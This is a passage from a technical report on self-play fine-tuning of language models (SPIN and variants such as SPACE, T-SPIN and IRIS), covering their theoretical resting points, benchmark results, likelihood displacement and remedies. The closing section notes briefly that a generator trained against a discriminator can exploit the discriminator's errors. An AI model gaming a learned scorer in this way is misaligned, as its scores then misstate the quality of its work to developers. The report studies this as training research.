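| With fixed noise | 59.6 | 59.4 | 58.7 |
| With trainable noise | 60.2 | 59.8 | 59.2 |
| With relabelling only | 59.7 | 59.6 | 58.8 |

Trainable noise did best in each round, but its lead over SPIN was at most 1.2 points. Without repeated runs, we can't tell whether that lead is larger than the normal variation between runs. The scores with noise also fell from round to round. Since the ablation returned to SPIN's own model each time, it doesn't show whether noise alone would keep a run improving.

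### Arrival or stall

Wang and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B with SFT for two epochs on 50,000 of the demonstrators' answers and reached an average of 40.65, almost the same as five rounds of SPIN with the same amount of data. SFT on all 200,000 answers reached 42.01, above SPIN's best round. GSM8K and IFEval account for 95% of that gain. The result conflicts with Chen and colleagues' finding that another epoch of SFT made the same model worse, perhaps because the learning rates differed. But if SFT can still improve the starting model this much, Zephyr-7B could probably have learned more from the demonstrators' answers than it had when SPIN plateaued. Together with the unequal log-probabilities, this makes it more likely that SPIN stalled than that it converged.

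The case is clearer for Mistral-7B. In the same paper, SFT on the full dataset raised its average from 42.51 to 44.17, while SPIN never got it above 42.60. This model had not been through SFT, so its SFT gradient was far from zero and it should have had plenty to learn from SPIN. Its answers may have been too easy to tell apart from the demonstrators'. In one of the paper's examples, the untrained model was asked for a thank-you card to an organisation and wrote ten questions about the organisation instead. A model can separate such answers from real ones by making lists of questions less likely, and the loss then levels off before the model has learned to write the card.

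Li and colleagues ran their own variant of self-play on Qwen3-4B for six rounds, and the model's average score on four benchmarks levelled off after the third. They interpret this plateau as the expected upper limit of imitation. They may be right, but a model that had stalled short of that limit would produce the same curve, and they don't report how far the model was from the demonstrators in this run.

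Xie's run looks most like convergence, and Xie interprets it that way, because the gains are steady and shrink from round to round. But the last round copied Chen and colleagues' switch to λ = 5.0 and a lower learning rate, which would have slowed progress anyway. The best formulas gave the same result as the reference formula in only 87.1% of test cases. Many of the model's mistakes on new spreadsheets could therefore still be found by running the formulas, so the model had not matched its demonstrators there.

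## Changed objectives and where each comes to rest

Several research groups have responded to SPIN's plateaus by changing its loss. Among these variants, α-SPIN anchors training to the starting model, SPACE scores human and model-generated answers separately, and T-SPIN drops the frozen copy from the loss. All three papers report better or steadier scores than SPIN's, but only SPACE would come to rest at the human distribution if every round reached the minimum of its loss.

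With α-SPIN and T-SPIN, as with SPIN, an exact round makes every answer's score equal to the log density ratio plus a constant. But these two methods define the score differently from SPIN, so the model has to change differently to produce the same scores. The calculations of their resting points are original to this report and use the same idealised assumptions as the recursion for SPIN.

### α-SPIN: an anchor to the starting model

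In SPIN's game, the opponent pays a penalty for moving away from the newest model. *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* splits that penalty, giving a share α to the newest model and the rest to the base model that the run started from. The aim is to keep training from drifting away from what the base model does well. The split amounts to using SPIN's loss with a different reference model, a geometric mixture of the two:

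$$p_{\text{ref}}\;\propto\;p_t^{\,\alpha}\,p_{\text{base}}^{\,1-\alpha}$$

Suppose the negative examples come from the newest model. An exact round then sets $\lambda\log(p_{t+1}/p_{\text{ref}})$ equal to $\log(p_{\text{data}}/p_t)$ plus a constant. If the model has stopped changing, $p_{t+1}$ and $p_t$ are the same distribution $p^*$, and solving for it gives

$$p^*\;\propto\;p_{\text{data}}^{\,1-w}\,p_{\text{base}}^{\,w},\qquad w=\frac{\lambda(1-\alpha)}{1+\lambda(1-\alpha)}$$

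So α-SPIN settles at a weighted compromise between the demonstrators and the base model, and further rounds don't remove the base model's share. The paper reports results only for α = 0.95. At that setting, the base model's weight $w$ is 0.5% if λ is 0.1, 5% if λ is 1, and 20% if λ is 5. In the earlier example, with the demonstrators at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the base model at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the model trained with λ = 5 would settle at about 0.522, 0.302 and 0.175.

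The anchor doesn't make exact rounds more stable either. Each round of α-SPIN multiplies the log-probability gap from $p^*$ by $\alpha-1/\lambda$, compared with $1-1/\lambda$ for SPIN. With α = 0.95, convergence requires λ above 0.513 instead of 0.5, and at λ = 0.1 the factor is −9.05 instead of −9. α-SPIN adds a correction of the same size as SPIN's, but to a point further back than the current model, so a correction that was already too large overshoots slightly more.

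Real training evidently behaves differently. With α below 0.8, the models stayed so close to the base model that their scores hardly rose. The exact rule would predict this if λ were large, since $w$ is 50% for α = 0.8 and λ = 5. If λ is small, the more likely cause is that the loss levels off. After one round the model has moved away from the base model, so many pairs start the next round with a positive margin and a weaker gradient.

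### Playing against older models

The same paper's gemma-2b runs, which took their negative examples from one or two past models, used α = 0.95. Their averages over the three rounds were as follows.

| Source of negative examples | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two latest models | 46.65 | 47.19 | 47.60 |
| The latest model only | 46.63 | 46.57 | 46.69 |

With two opponents, GSM8K rose by 1.9 points and HellaSwag by 1.45, while MMLU fell by half a point. Both runs used the anchor, so the table measures the effect of the older opponent. The paper shows the anchor's effect only in charts of MT-Bench scores, where α-SPIN appears to score higher than SPIN in the humanities and in science and technology.

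Adding an older opponent changes the path of training but not its resting point, since all the opponents are identical once the model stops changing. Fictitious play extends this idea by drawing the negative examples equally from all earlier models. The name comes from game theory, where George Brown proposed in 1951 that each player should respond to the average of the opponent's past moves. In rock-paper-scissors, two players who each respond to the other's last move can cycle forever. A player who responds to the whole history reacts less and less to any single move.

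The effect on SPIN follows from another original calculation. For small log gaps, and counting the starting model among the opponents, the recursion becomes

$$g_{t+1}\approx g_t-\frac1\lambda\cdot\frac{g_0+g_1+\dots+g_t}{t+1}$$

With λ = 0.1, a gap of 1 becomes −9, 31, −46, 11 and 34 over the first five rounds. Under SPIN's own rule, it would be −729 after three. The gap shrinks in the long run for every positive λ, because each new model changes the average of past opponents less than the one before. But it shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. Training against old opponents does harm even when λ is well chosen. With λ = 1, the model matches the human distribution after one round, but the next three rounds produce gaps of −0.5, −0.67 and −0.63 because training keeps pushing the model away from mistakes it no longer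 makes.

The paper recommends fictitious play from the third round on. The charts show gains in writing, role-play and science from adding it to SPIN, and a slight loss in reasoning from adding it to α-SPIN. These are differences between single runs, judged on a small set of conversations.

Another variant addresses a mismatch in α-SPIN, whose negative examples come from past models while its loss measures change from the mixture. If the negative examples also came from the mixture, an exact round with λ = 1 would give $p_{\text{data}}$, because the mixture would cancel as the noise does in noise-contrastive estimation. But a geometric mixture of two language models is hard to sample from, because the probabilities of whole answers need a common scaling factor that can't be computed one token at a time. The paper therefore trained a separate sampler with GFlowNets, a technique for generating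 samples in proportion to a given reward. Scores fell from the second round on, which the paper attributes to poor tuning of the sampler.

### SPACE: two separate classifications

*SPACE* replaces the comparison within a pair by two separate classifications. With μ sampled answers for every human one, its loss is

$$L=-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{data}}}\log\frac{p_\theta(y)}{p_\theta(y)+\mu\,p_t(y)}\;-\;\mu\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim p_t}\log\frac{\mu\,p_t(y')}{p_\theta(y')+\mu\,p_t(y')}$$

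This is noise-contrastive estimation with the frozen copy as the noise. It contains no λ, so the model learns the density ratio without rescaling it. An exact round therefore reaches $p_{\text{data}}$ from any starting point, and further rounds would change nothing.

The paper's Theorem 2 states that the loss is minimized at $p_{\text{data}}$. Each answer has a true probability of having come from a demonstrator, and the model implies another. Up to an additive constant, the loss is the average KL divergence between the two. This average is zero only if they agree for every answer, which implies $p_\theta=p_{\text{data}}$. Theorem 3 states that a model that reaches $p_{\text{data}}$ stays there in the next round. This follows from Theorem 2, which holds for any frozen copy. The published proof of Theorem 3 wrongly treats the generated answer as identical to the demonstrator's whenever the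 two distributions are equal, but the conclusion is still correct.

Both theorems assume that some setting of the network's parameters reproduces $p_{\text{data}}$ exactly, and neither shows that training reaches the minimum. If no setting does, SPACE can stall in the same place as SPIN. By Goodfellow's argument, the first expected step of a SPACE round is $\mu/(1+\mu)$ times an SFT step, so it is zero wherever the expected SFT step is zero.

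The paper's case for separate scoring starts from pairs in which the model has reproduced the demonstrator's answer. SPIN's loss for such a pair is 0.69 whatever the model does. In SPACE, with μ = 1, the pair contributes

$$\log(1+e^{-r})+\log(1+e^{r}),\qquad r=\log\frac{p_\theta(y)}{p_t(y)}$$

This loss is smallest, at 1.39, when the answer's probability is unchanged, and rises to 2.25 if that probability changes by a factor of $e^2$ in either direction. Training on an identical pair therefore pulls the answer's probability toward its old value, whereas in SPIN such a pair has no effect.

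On average, however, this difference is small. In the earlier example, where training raises an evenly split model's probability for A from 50% to 73%, SPIN's average loss rises by 0.060 with λ = 1, and SPACE's rises by 0.065. With λ = 0.1, SPIN's rises about a hundredth as much. If SPACE is steadier near the human distribution, its lack of a small λ explains this better than its treatment of identical pairs does.

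Mistral-7B's score rose in every round, from 48.42 to 50.18, 51.48, 51.83, 52.03 and 52.43. About three quarters of the gain came from GSM8K, IFEval and TruthfulQA. Zephyr-7B's score rose from 44.88 to 49.00, also without a decline. For comparison, the paper adapted two other pairwise losses to self-play, and both gave more erratic results. With one of them, S-IPO, Zephyr-7B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 32.26% to 16.72% in the third round. Each result comes from a single run, but ten rises in ten rounds on two models are unlikely to be due to chance.

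It is unclear whether SPACE brought Mistral-7B to the human distribution. After the first round, the scores of the demonstrators' answers hovered around zero, which the paper interprets as the model exploring near an optimum. Yet the margin between the demonstrators' answers and the model's own kept growing in later rounds. If the two distributions had matched, the model could have separated the answers only by memorising particular ones. Scoring held-out pairs would show whether memorisation was the cause.

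### More negative examples per human answer

Generated answers are much easier to obtain than human ones, so it is natural to use more of them. The paper tested three and seven per human answer on Mistral-7B.

| Generated answers per human answer | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Hours per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.18 | 51.48 | 51.83 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 51.25 | 51.80 | 51.83 | 11.3 |
| 7 | 51.06 | 51.67 | 51.75 | 18.4 |

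The extra generated answers gave an early advantage that had disappeared by the third round. Most of that advantage came from IFEval, where the first-round score rose from 26.96 to 36.05 with three generated answers. By the third round, GSM8K accuracy was about four points lower with three or seven answers than with one.

In theory, more negative examples should help modestly. Near the human distribution, the variance of the estimate is $1+1/\mu$ times that of SFT, which is 2 for one generated answer, 1.33 for three and 1.14 for seven. More negative examples can therefore reduce the random error that self-contrast adds, but the total variance stays above SFT's. The larger runs also trained for two to four times as long per round, which could by itself explain the head start.

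### T-SPIN: no reference model

Wang and colleagues noticed that SPIN's score can favour the demonstrator's answer even while the model gives its own answer the higher probability. Their method, T-SPIN, removes the frozen copy so that the score is simply a multiple of the log-probability. It also adds a third answer, $y_0$, sampled from the model at the very start of the run:

$$L=\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(\alpha\log p_\theta(y)-\alpha\log p_\theta(y')\big)+\beta\,\ell\big(\alpha\log p_\theta(y')-\alpha\log p_\theta(y_0)\big)\Big]$$

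The first term of T-SPIN's objective compares the demonstrator's answer with the latest model's. The second, historical term compares the latest model's answer with the initial model's, and should keep supplying a training signal after the first has faded. T-SPIN also changes the opponent's side of the game. SPIN penalises the opponent for moving away from the old model, while T-SPIN rewards it for entropy, or spreading its probability over many answers. The weight of that reward is α, which is unrelated to the α in α-SPIN.

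The reward for spreading moves the resting point. Leaving out the historical term, an exact round sets $\alpha\log p_{t+1}$ equal to $\log(p_{\text{data}}/p_t)$ plus a constant, so

$$p_{t+1}\;\propto\;\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}}{p_t}\right)^{1/\alpha},\qquad p^*\;\propto\;p_{\text{data}}^{\,1/(1+\alpha)}$$

For every positive α, this resting point is flatter than the human distribution. If demonstrators give three answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, then with α = 1, the default in the experiments, the model settles at about 0.415, 0.322 and 0.263. A model that already matched its demonstrators would move away from them, because the ratio $p_{\text{data}}/p_t$ would be 1 for every answer and one exact round would make all possible answers equally likely. A text model would then produce random tokens.

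Exact training would not settle at the flatter distribution either. Each round multiplies the model's deviation from it by $-1/\alpha$, so with α = 1 the model alternates between two distributions. For example, it moves from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.217, 0.261 and 0.522, and then back. A larger α makes the process converge, but to an even flatter distribution. Reducing α below 1 moves the resting point closer to the demonstrators' distribution, but the process then diverges.

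The calculation describes the first round completely, because Wang and colleagues set β to zero there. In later rounds β is 0.1, and the historical term pushes the model away from its starting point. The complete method's resting point would then also depend on the initial model, and there is no equally simple formula for it.

### What happened in the T-SPIN runs

Zephyr-7B's average score rose in each of five rounds, from 38.56 to 39.75, 42.56, 42.79, 43.23 and 43.47. IFEval, which went from 2.76 to 31.08, and GSM8K account for 88% of the gain. Mistral-7B's average also rose without alternating between gains and losses, from 42.51 to 45.02, which is above the 44.17 that SFT reached with four times as many human answers.

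In an ablation without the historical term, Zephyr-7B scored 39.75, 39.45, 41.63, 41.64 and 41.79, ending 1.7 points below the full method. Almost half of that difference came from IFEval. Its GSM8K score was also erratic, dropping from 36.20% to 29.89% in the second round before recovering. The term probably helped, but the model still gained three points without it and then levelled off, even though the exact version of this loss alternates forever.

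As with SPIN, the likely reason is that training stops long before the minimum. Wang and colleagues varied α between 0.1 and 1 in the second round and found little effect on the scores, although the exact rule would multiply the distance from the resting point by −10 at α = 0.1 and by −1 at α = 1. Their sample letters also show no sign of a flattened distribution. When prompted for a thank-you card, the models from the third and fourth rounds both opened by expressing their "deepest gratitude for the incredible work you did during the recent crisis".

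Wang and colleagues also report that the demonstrators' answers had higher log-probabilities than the model's own throughout T-SPIN training, which they consider desirable. But a model that matched its demonstrators would give both kinds of answer the same average log-probability. At the flattened resting point in the example, the demonstrators' answers average −1.05 and the model's own −1.08. Either flattening or memorised training answers could therefore produce the reported pattern, so it doesn't show that the model has recovered the human distribution.

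### Successors in 2026

Liao and colleagues replace SPIN's loss with one that has an adjustable order, written $k$ here. With $r=\log(p_\theta/p_t)$, their IRIS loss is

$$-\frac{1}{k-1}\log\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{data}}}e^{(k-1)r}+\frac1k\log\mathbb{E}_{p_t}e^{kr}$$

They prove that its minimum is at $p_{\text{data}}$ for every positive $k$ other than 1, so a round that minimizes it exactly reaches $p_{\text{data}}$, as in SPACE. For a language model, the limit $k\to1$ is SFT, although they present it as the regime of SPIN. In this limit, the second term becomes the logarithm of the average of $p_\theta/p_t$ over the old model's answers. That average is the sum of the new model's probabilities, which is 1, so the term is zero. This leaves the average of $-\log p_\theta$ over the human answers, up to a constant.

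IRIS adjusts $k$ according to the average difference in score between human and generated answers at the start of a round. As printed, the formula would always give $k=1$, because the model and its frozen copy are identical at that point and every score is zero. In Liao and colleagues' plot, $k$ begins near 3, so their code must measure the difference in some other way. With $k$ fixed at 0.5, 1.5 and 2, Zephyr-7B's best averages were 41.67, 43.14 and 42.86, compared with 44.57 when $k$ was adjusted. All of these runs have the same exact resting point, so the differences in these averages must come from the path training takes.

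Li and colleagues' variant, SPIF, penalises squared scores. With equal numbers of human and generated answers, the best score is proportional to $(p_{\text{data}}-p_t)/(p_{\text{data}}+p_t)$, again by this report's own calculation. This score is zero everywhere when the distributions match. It has an upper limit even for an answer that the frozen copy almost never gives, where SPIN's score could be 20 nats or more. The limit prevents the enormous corrections that a small λ would otherwise require.

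*Team-Based Self-Play With Dual Adaptive Weighting for Fine-Tuning LLMs* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the last three models both as opponents and as reference models. The method, TPAW, also multiplies the score of a human answer by a factor η above 1 whenever that answer has not gained probability. This penalizes losses of probability more heavily, and it lets training come to rest anywhere in a region instead of at a single point. If the last three models are the same and no answer's density ratio is more than η times another's, no change to the model lowers the loss. This calculation is also original to this report. The region is probably small in practice, since the ratios for long answers tend to differ by much larger factors.

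On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the first round of TPAW, which has no older models to draw on, averaged 57.27 on the six older leaderboard tests, compared with 57.13 for SPIN. In the same experiment, SPIN improved on those tests in all four rounds, from 56.28 to 57.61, but peaked in the third round on a newer, harder set.

Changing which samples are used for training can move the resting point even if the loss stays the same. Xie discards low-quality generated spreadsheet formulas before training. Exact training would then come to rest when the remaining formulas matched the demonstrators', even though the model would still produce the low-quality ones.

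### Scores against resting points

Liao and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B with several of these methods on the same 50,000 human answers.

| Method | Human distribution a resting point of exact training? | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPACE | Yes | 41.10 | 41.48 | 41.88 | 42.21 | 42.40 |
| T-SPIN | No, for its first term alone | 39.90 | 42.51 | 42.90 | 43.36 | 43.56 |
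| SPIF | Yes | 40.64 | 41.69 | 42.40 | 42.18 | 41.91 |
| IRIS | Yes | 40.90 | 43.12 | 43.77 | 44.28 | 44.57 |

The benchmark scores don't follow from the resting points. T-SPIN scored higher overall than SPACE, and SPIF's scores declined after the third round even though its resting point is the human distribution. T-SPIN's lead over SPACE comes entirely from IFEval, where it scored 30.84 against 17.12. On the other nine benchmarks, SPACE was ahead by about 0.2 points on average.

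A model's scores can therefore be stable without the model having recovered the human distribution, and these experiments measure only the scores. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a mathematical survey, describes SPIN's aim as recovering "a demonstration-level policy", which could mean a model that answers as well as its demonstrators or one whose answers have the same distribution as theirs. A benchmark average is some evidence that a model answers as well, but testing whether the distributions match requires measuring the log-probabilities it assigns to unseen human answers and training new classifiers to tell its answers from human ones.

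## When human text itself becomes less likely

Self-contrastive fine-tuning can lower the probability of the answers it is meant to favour. SPIN's loss depends only on how much the probability of the human answer has changed relative to that of the model's answer. Both answers can therefore become less likely while the loss keeps falling, and the probability they lose goes to text outside both sets of answers. Researchers have seen human answers lose probability during SPIN, but most evidence about the causes comes from DPO, which applies the same formula to other pairs of answers.

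### Falling rewards and low log-probabilities

*SPACE* plots the rewards of human and generated answers during the first round of SPIN. An answer's reward is λ times the change in its log-probability from the frozen copy to the model being trained, so a falling reward means that the answer is becoming less likely. Both rewards fell, and the gap between them grew, as intended, only because the generated answers' reward fell faster. Under SPACE's own loss, which scores each answer separately, the human answers' reward rose.

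In nearly half of the training pairs in SPIN's second round, the human answer had a higher reward but a lower log-probability than the model's answer. This mismatch led Wang and colleagues to drop the frozen copy. But even if the two distributions were equal, the human answer would be less likely in about half of all pairs. The falling rewards in *SPACE* are more worrying, because they show human answers losing probability over time.

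The average first update of a round is a scaled-down SFT step, so it raises the human answers' average log-probability or leaves it unchanged. This fall must therefore come from later updates, random error or adjusted sampling. If SFT had already converged on the same answers, their average log-probability would be at a maximum, and any further change to the model could only lower it. Some of the fall may therefore be the loss of memorised wording, which would do no harm if unseen human answers kept their probability. Measuring the probability of unseen answers would show whether they did.

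### How both answers can lose probability

Suppose a model must reply to a statement with No, Never or Yes. The demonstrator's answer is No and the model's sampled answer is Never. The model has one adjustable number, which measures how negative its reply should be. Lowering this number by $m$ lowers the score of No by $m$ and the score of Never by $2m$, and raises the score of Yes by $m$. The margin between No and Never is then exactly $m$, so the loss falls for as long as training lowers the number. With λ = 1, the results are:

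| Margin | Loss | No | Never | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.83 |

The demonstrator's answer, "No", becomes slightly more likely at first, then loses most of its probability to "Yes", which neither the demonstrator nor the model gave. If each answer had its own score, training would raise the score of "No" and lower that of "Never", so "No" could only become more likely. It becomes less likely because the answers share a parameter, as they do in any neural network.

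The gradient calculation in *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) leads to a general condition. After a small step on one pair, the change in the human answer's log-probability has the same sign as

$$\|\nabla\log p_\theta(y)\|^2-\nabla\log p_\theta(y)\cdot\nabla\log p_\theta(y')$$

The first term is the direct push on the human answer $y$. The second is the side effect of lowering the probability of the model's answer $y'$, and it is large when the two gradients point the same way, as they tend to for similar answers. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes an experiment in which one training step in favour of an answer also raised the probability of versions with a few synonyms or punctuation marks changed. Lowering the probability of a model's answer should likewise lower that of a human answer that resembles it. As SPIN succeeds,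 the two answers in each pair become more alike, so this side effect should grow.

Overshoot and displacement both make human text less likely, but they can move the probability to different answers. In overshoot, an exact SPIN round with a small λ moves it to answers that demonstrators gave more often than the model did. Displacement can move it to answers that neither the demonstrators nor the model gave. Reading samples from the new model should help distinguish overshoot from displacement.

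### Experiments with single words and refusals

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named the phenomenon likelihood displacement, in which the average log-probability of the preferred answers falls even as the training loss falls. They call it benign if the answers that become more likely are as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

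Their simplest experiment used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They trained each model for one epoch of SFT on the preferred one-word answers, then with DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the largest drop during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Preferred over | Probability of the preferred word | Notable words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
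| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah, no |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes (other spellings) |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | sure, Maybe, No, Never |

Razin and colleagues trace the drop in likelihood to the vectors that the network uses to score words. Training moves the model's internal state along the difference between the vectors for the preferred and rejected words. If those two words are similar, most of what they share cancels, and the remaining direction may favour a word with the opposite meaning, as in the example with No, Never and Yes. Neither text length nor conflict between training examples can be the cause here, because the drop occurs with one prompt and one-word answers.

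For longer answers, they derived a similarity score called CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity). It adds up the network's internal states over each answer, takes the inner product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared length of the preferred answer's sum. They trained models on sets of 512 pairs with different scores. The higher a set's score, the more the probability of its preferred answers fell, while in low-scoring sets that probability rose. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the fall.

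Displacement made models refuse fewer unsafe requests in a test by Razin and colleagues. They sampled two answers per request from a model that already refused most of the requests, and trained it with DPO to prefer refusals. In over 70% of pairs, both answers were refusals. After training, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In these pairs, as in SPIN's, the rejected answer was a recent sample from the model and often similar to the preferred one.

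Razin and colleagues did not test SPIN, where the effect should be weaker near the human distribution. There, the same kind of answer is the positive example about as often as the negative one, so many of the changes to its probability cancel. Razin and colleagues also note that displacement may often be benign in general instruction-following, since DPO usually improves models there. But even benign displacement works against convergence. If a paraphrase gains probability at the expense of the wording that people use, the model's answers may be just as good, but its distribution has moved further from the human distribution.

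### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, studied what happens when training pushes a single token down. The gradient lowers that token's score and raises every other token's score in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely token's score rises most. If four tokens have probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and training pushes down the last one with a step of size one, the new probabilities are about 0.803, 0.139, 0.056 and 0.002. The rejected token lost less than 0.01, but the top token gained 0.10, mostly from the two middle tokens, which training wasn't trying to push down.

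Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They proved that when training updates only the model's final layer, the rejected token must lose probability and the most likely other token must gain it. The remaining tokens tend to lose probability too when the distribution is already peaked, and more so when the rejected token was already unlikely. The proof leaves out the upward push on the preferred answer. That push can offset the downward push on the rejected answer where both answers share the same preceding text, but two long answers soon diverge.

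To look for the effect in real training, they ran DPO on 5,000 preference pairs with Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the preferred answer, the rejected answer, rephrasings of both and several kinds of unrelated text. Nearly all of these became less likely. But the total log-probability of the most likely token at each position of the preferred answer rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs, so the model was giving much more probability to tokens it already rated most likely. They suggest this could explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after such training.

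The decline was faster after ten epochs of SFT than after one, probably because SFT had made the distribution more peaked. SPIN also starts from a model that has been through SFT, but Ren and Sutherland count it among the methods that weaken squeezing, because its negative examples are samples from the model and so are likely at first. Squeezing disappears when averaged over fresh samples, because the model's likely tokens are also the ones that training pushes down most often, and the pushes cancel exactly. The same cancellation makes the first expected step an SFT step. But later in the round, SPIN is still using the old samples, which training has made unlikely, so pushing them down further causes squeezing. Ren and Sutherland did not track methods that sample from the current model, so how much SPIN squeezes in practice is unknown.

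Later papers describe when the effect is worst. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, points to "easy negatives", rejected answers for which the loss is already small but the downward push is still large and noisy. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* attributes the effect to curvature, because downward pushes enlarge prediction errors fastest in the directions where the loss curves most. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) finds similar downward pushes in reinforcement learning and in methods for making models forget data, so the effect is not specific to DPO.

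### Text that one side never produces

Displacement can move probability to text that no training pair contains. A related problem, support mismatch, arises when only people or only the model produce some kind of text. An exact SPIN round multiplies the model's old probability for an answer by a power of the ratio of human to model probability, with the power set by λ, and then normalises the result. An answer to which the model gives zero probability stays at zero however often people give it, and a single round removes any answer that people never give, because its ratio is zero for every value of λ.

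A softmax model never gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, so in theory an exact round could bring back any answer that people give. But real training uses a limited number of samples rather than the ratio itself.

Suppose a round has 50,000 prompts with one sampled answer each, and the model makes some mistake in one answer out of 100,000. There is a 61% chance that no sample contains the mistake, in which case no pair directly trains the model to avoid it. Conversely, if people give some kind of answer 1% of the time and the model gives it once in a million, it will appear about 500 times among the positive examples and almost certainly never among the negative ones. The pairs are then enough to show that the ratio of human to model frequency is large, but not whether it is 200 or 10,000, which is a small-sample version of the density chasm. The loss also provides no signal for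 when the model has begun to give this kind of answer often enough.

Sampling new answers every round partly corrects displacement, which DPO on a fixed dataset does not do. If displacement has made Yes the model's reply 83% of the time, about 83% of the next round's negative examples will be Yes, and training will lower its probability. This correction comes one round late, so displacement from the last round is never corrected. Sampling at a low temperature or with truncation also keeps unlikely text out of the negative examples. The released model can therefore still contain displaced probability.

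### Pairs that training can separate perfectly

With one human answer and one sampled answer per prompt, hardly any long text appears as both, so nothing in the data limits the margins. A large enough network can separate every training pair, and the logistic loss then keeps falling as the margins grow, without ever reaching a minimum.

A probability can't exceed one, so a human answer with a log-probability of −200 can gain at most 200 nats, while the log-probability of the sampled answer can fall without limit. Beyond some point, the margin between them can grow only if the model's old answers become less likely. The loss is also close to zero even when the human answer has a tiny probability, as long as the other answer's is far smaller. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on DPO's tendency to drive both probabilities toward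 zero.

With ordinary gradient descent at a fixed learning rate, the margin grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. At λ = 0.1, once a pair is well separated, each further 10 nats of margin multiplies the total number of steps by about 2.7. But RMSProp, the optimiser in the SPIN experiments, enlarges small gradients and can reach the same margin much sooner. SFT on the same data can also memorise the human answers, but its loss rises whenever their average log-probability falls.

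### What the remedies change

Adding an SFT term to the loss penalises displacement directly:

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{SPIN}}(\theta)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{data}}}\log p_\theta(y)$$

In the example with No, Never and Yes, setting both λ and γ to 1 puts the minimum at a margin of about 0.8, where No has a probability of 0.53. The human distribution also remains a fixed point with the term added, because once the frozen copy matches that distribution, both parts of the loss have their minimum there if data is unlimited. With limited data, the term protects the human answers in the training set but doesn't prevent memorisation, and the model can still reduce the loss by making the sampled answers less likely.

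In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, adding an SFT term prevented the drop in refusals. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusals more than the SFT term did. This filter suits DPO better than SPIN because CHES treats the preferred and rejected answers differently. Filtering by it would break the symmetry that makes the human distribution a fixed point of SPIN.

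*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes much of the displacement to a few outlier tokens. If the probability of a single token falls from one half to one in a million, the log-likelihood of the whole answer falls by about 13 nats. A regularisation term that acts on such tokens kept the likelihood of the preferred answers roughly constant throughout DPO training.

To counter this, Ren and Sutherland ran SFT on both the preferred and the rejected answers before DPO, so that the rejected ones would no longer be unlikely. After four epochs of DPO, the resulting model's answers beat those of a model trained the usual way in 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude. The same step would do little for SPIN, because its negative examples are already likely and SFT on a model's own fresh samples has an average gradient of zero.

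IPO (identity preference optimisation) sets a target for the margin instead of rewarding ever larger ones. Its loss is

$$\left(m-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

where τ is a constant that developers choose. This removes the incentive for unlimited margins, but it still constrains only a difference. In the three-word example, a target of 0.5 would leave No at 0.55, and a target of 2 would leave it at 0.15. Razin and colleagues found displacement with IPO similar to that with DPO.

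An original calculation shows that when IPO takes its negative examples from the model itself and has unlimited data, the best change in an answer's log-probability, apart from a constant, has the same bounded form as the best score in SPIF and never exceeds $1/(2\tau)$ in size. The human distribution is a fixed point, and near it each round multiplies the log gap by about $1-1/(4\tau)$. The gap shrinks only if τ is above 1/8, so a bounded target can also overshoot, though by a limited amount per round. In *SPACE*'s test of this method on Mistral-7B, the average benchmark score began at 48.42 and stayed between 48.13 and 48.54 for five rounds. The bound did not lead to progress on these benchmarks, but the scores don't measure whether it kept the human answers from becoming less likely.

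Stopping early ends training before the harm outweighs the gain, without changing the loss function. In the three-word example, the best margin to stop at is 0.5. Ren and Sutherland saw the same pattern in several models, where the preferred answers first became more likely and then less so. The training loss doesn't show this turn, because it falls throughout. Developers can find the turn by setting aside some human answers, measuring their log-probability every few hundred updates, and keeping the version of the model with the highest average.

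## Training against a separate discriminator

In SPIN, one network both writes the answers and scores them, so training it to score an answer lower also changes the probability of its other answers. A second network, the discriminator, can score the answers instead, while the language model trains to raise the scores of its own. In theory, this can move a model past the point where SFT and SPIN stall, but it also lets the model exploit the discriminator's errors. In the best-documented runs, the quality of the answers improved, but they were still easy to tell from the demonstrators'.

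### The game in steps

The language model, called the generator, usually starts from SFT. Training then repeats four steps:

1. Sample several answers from the generator to each prompt in a batch.
2. Train the discriminator to score the demonstrators' answers above the sampled ones.
3. Score the sampled answers with the updated discriminator.
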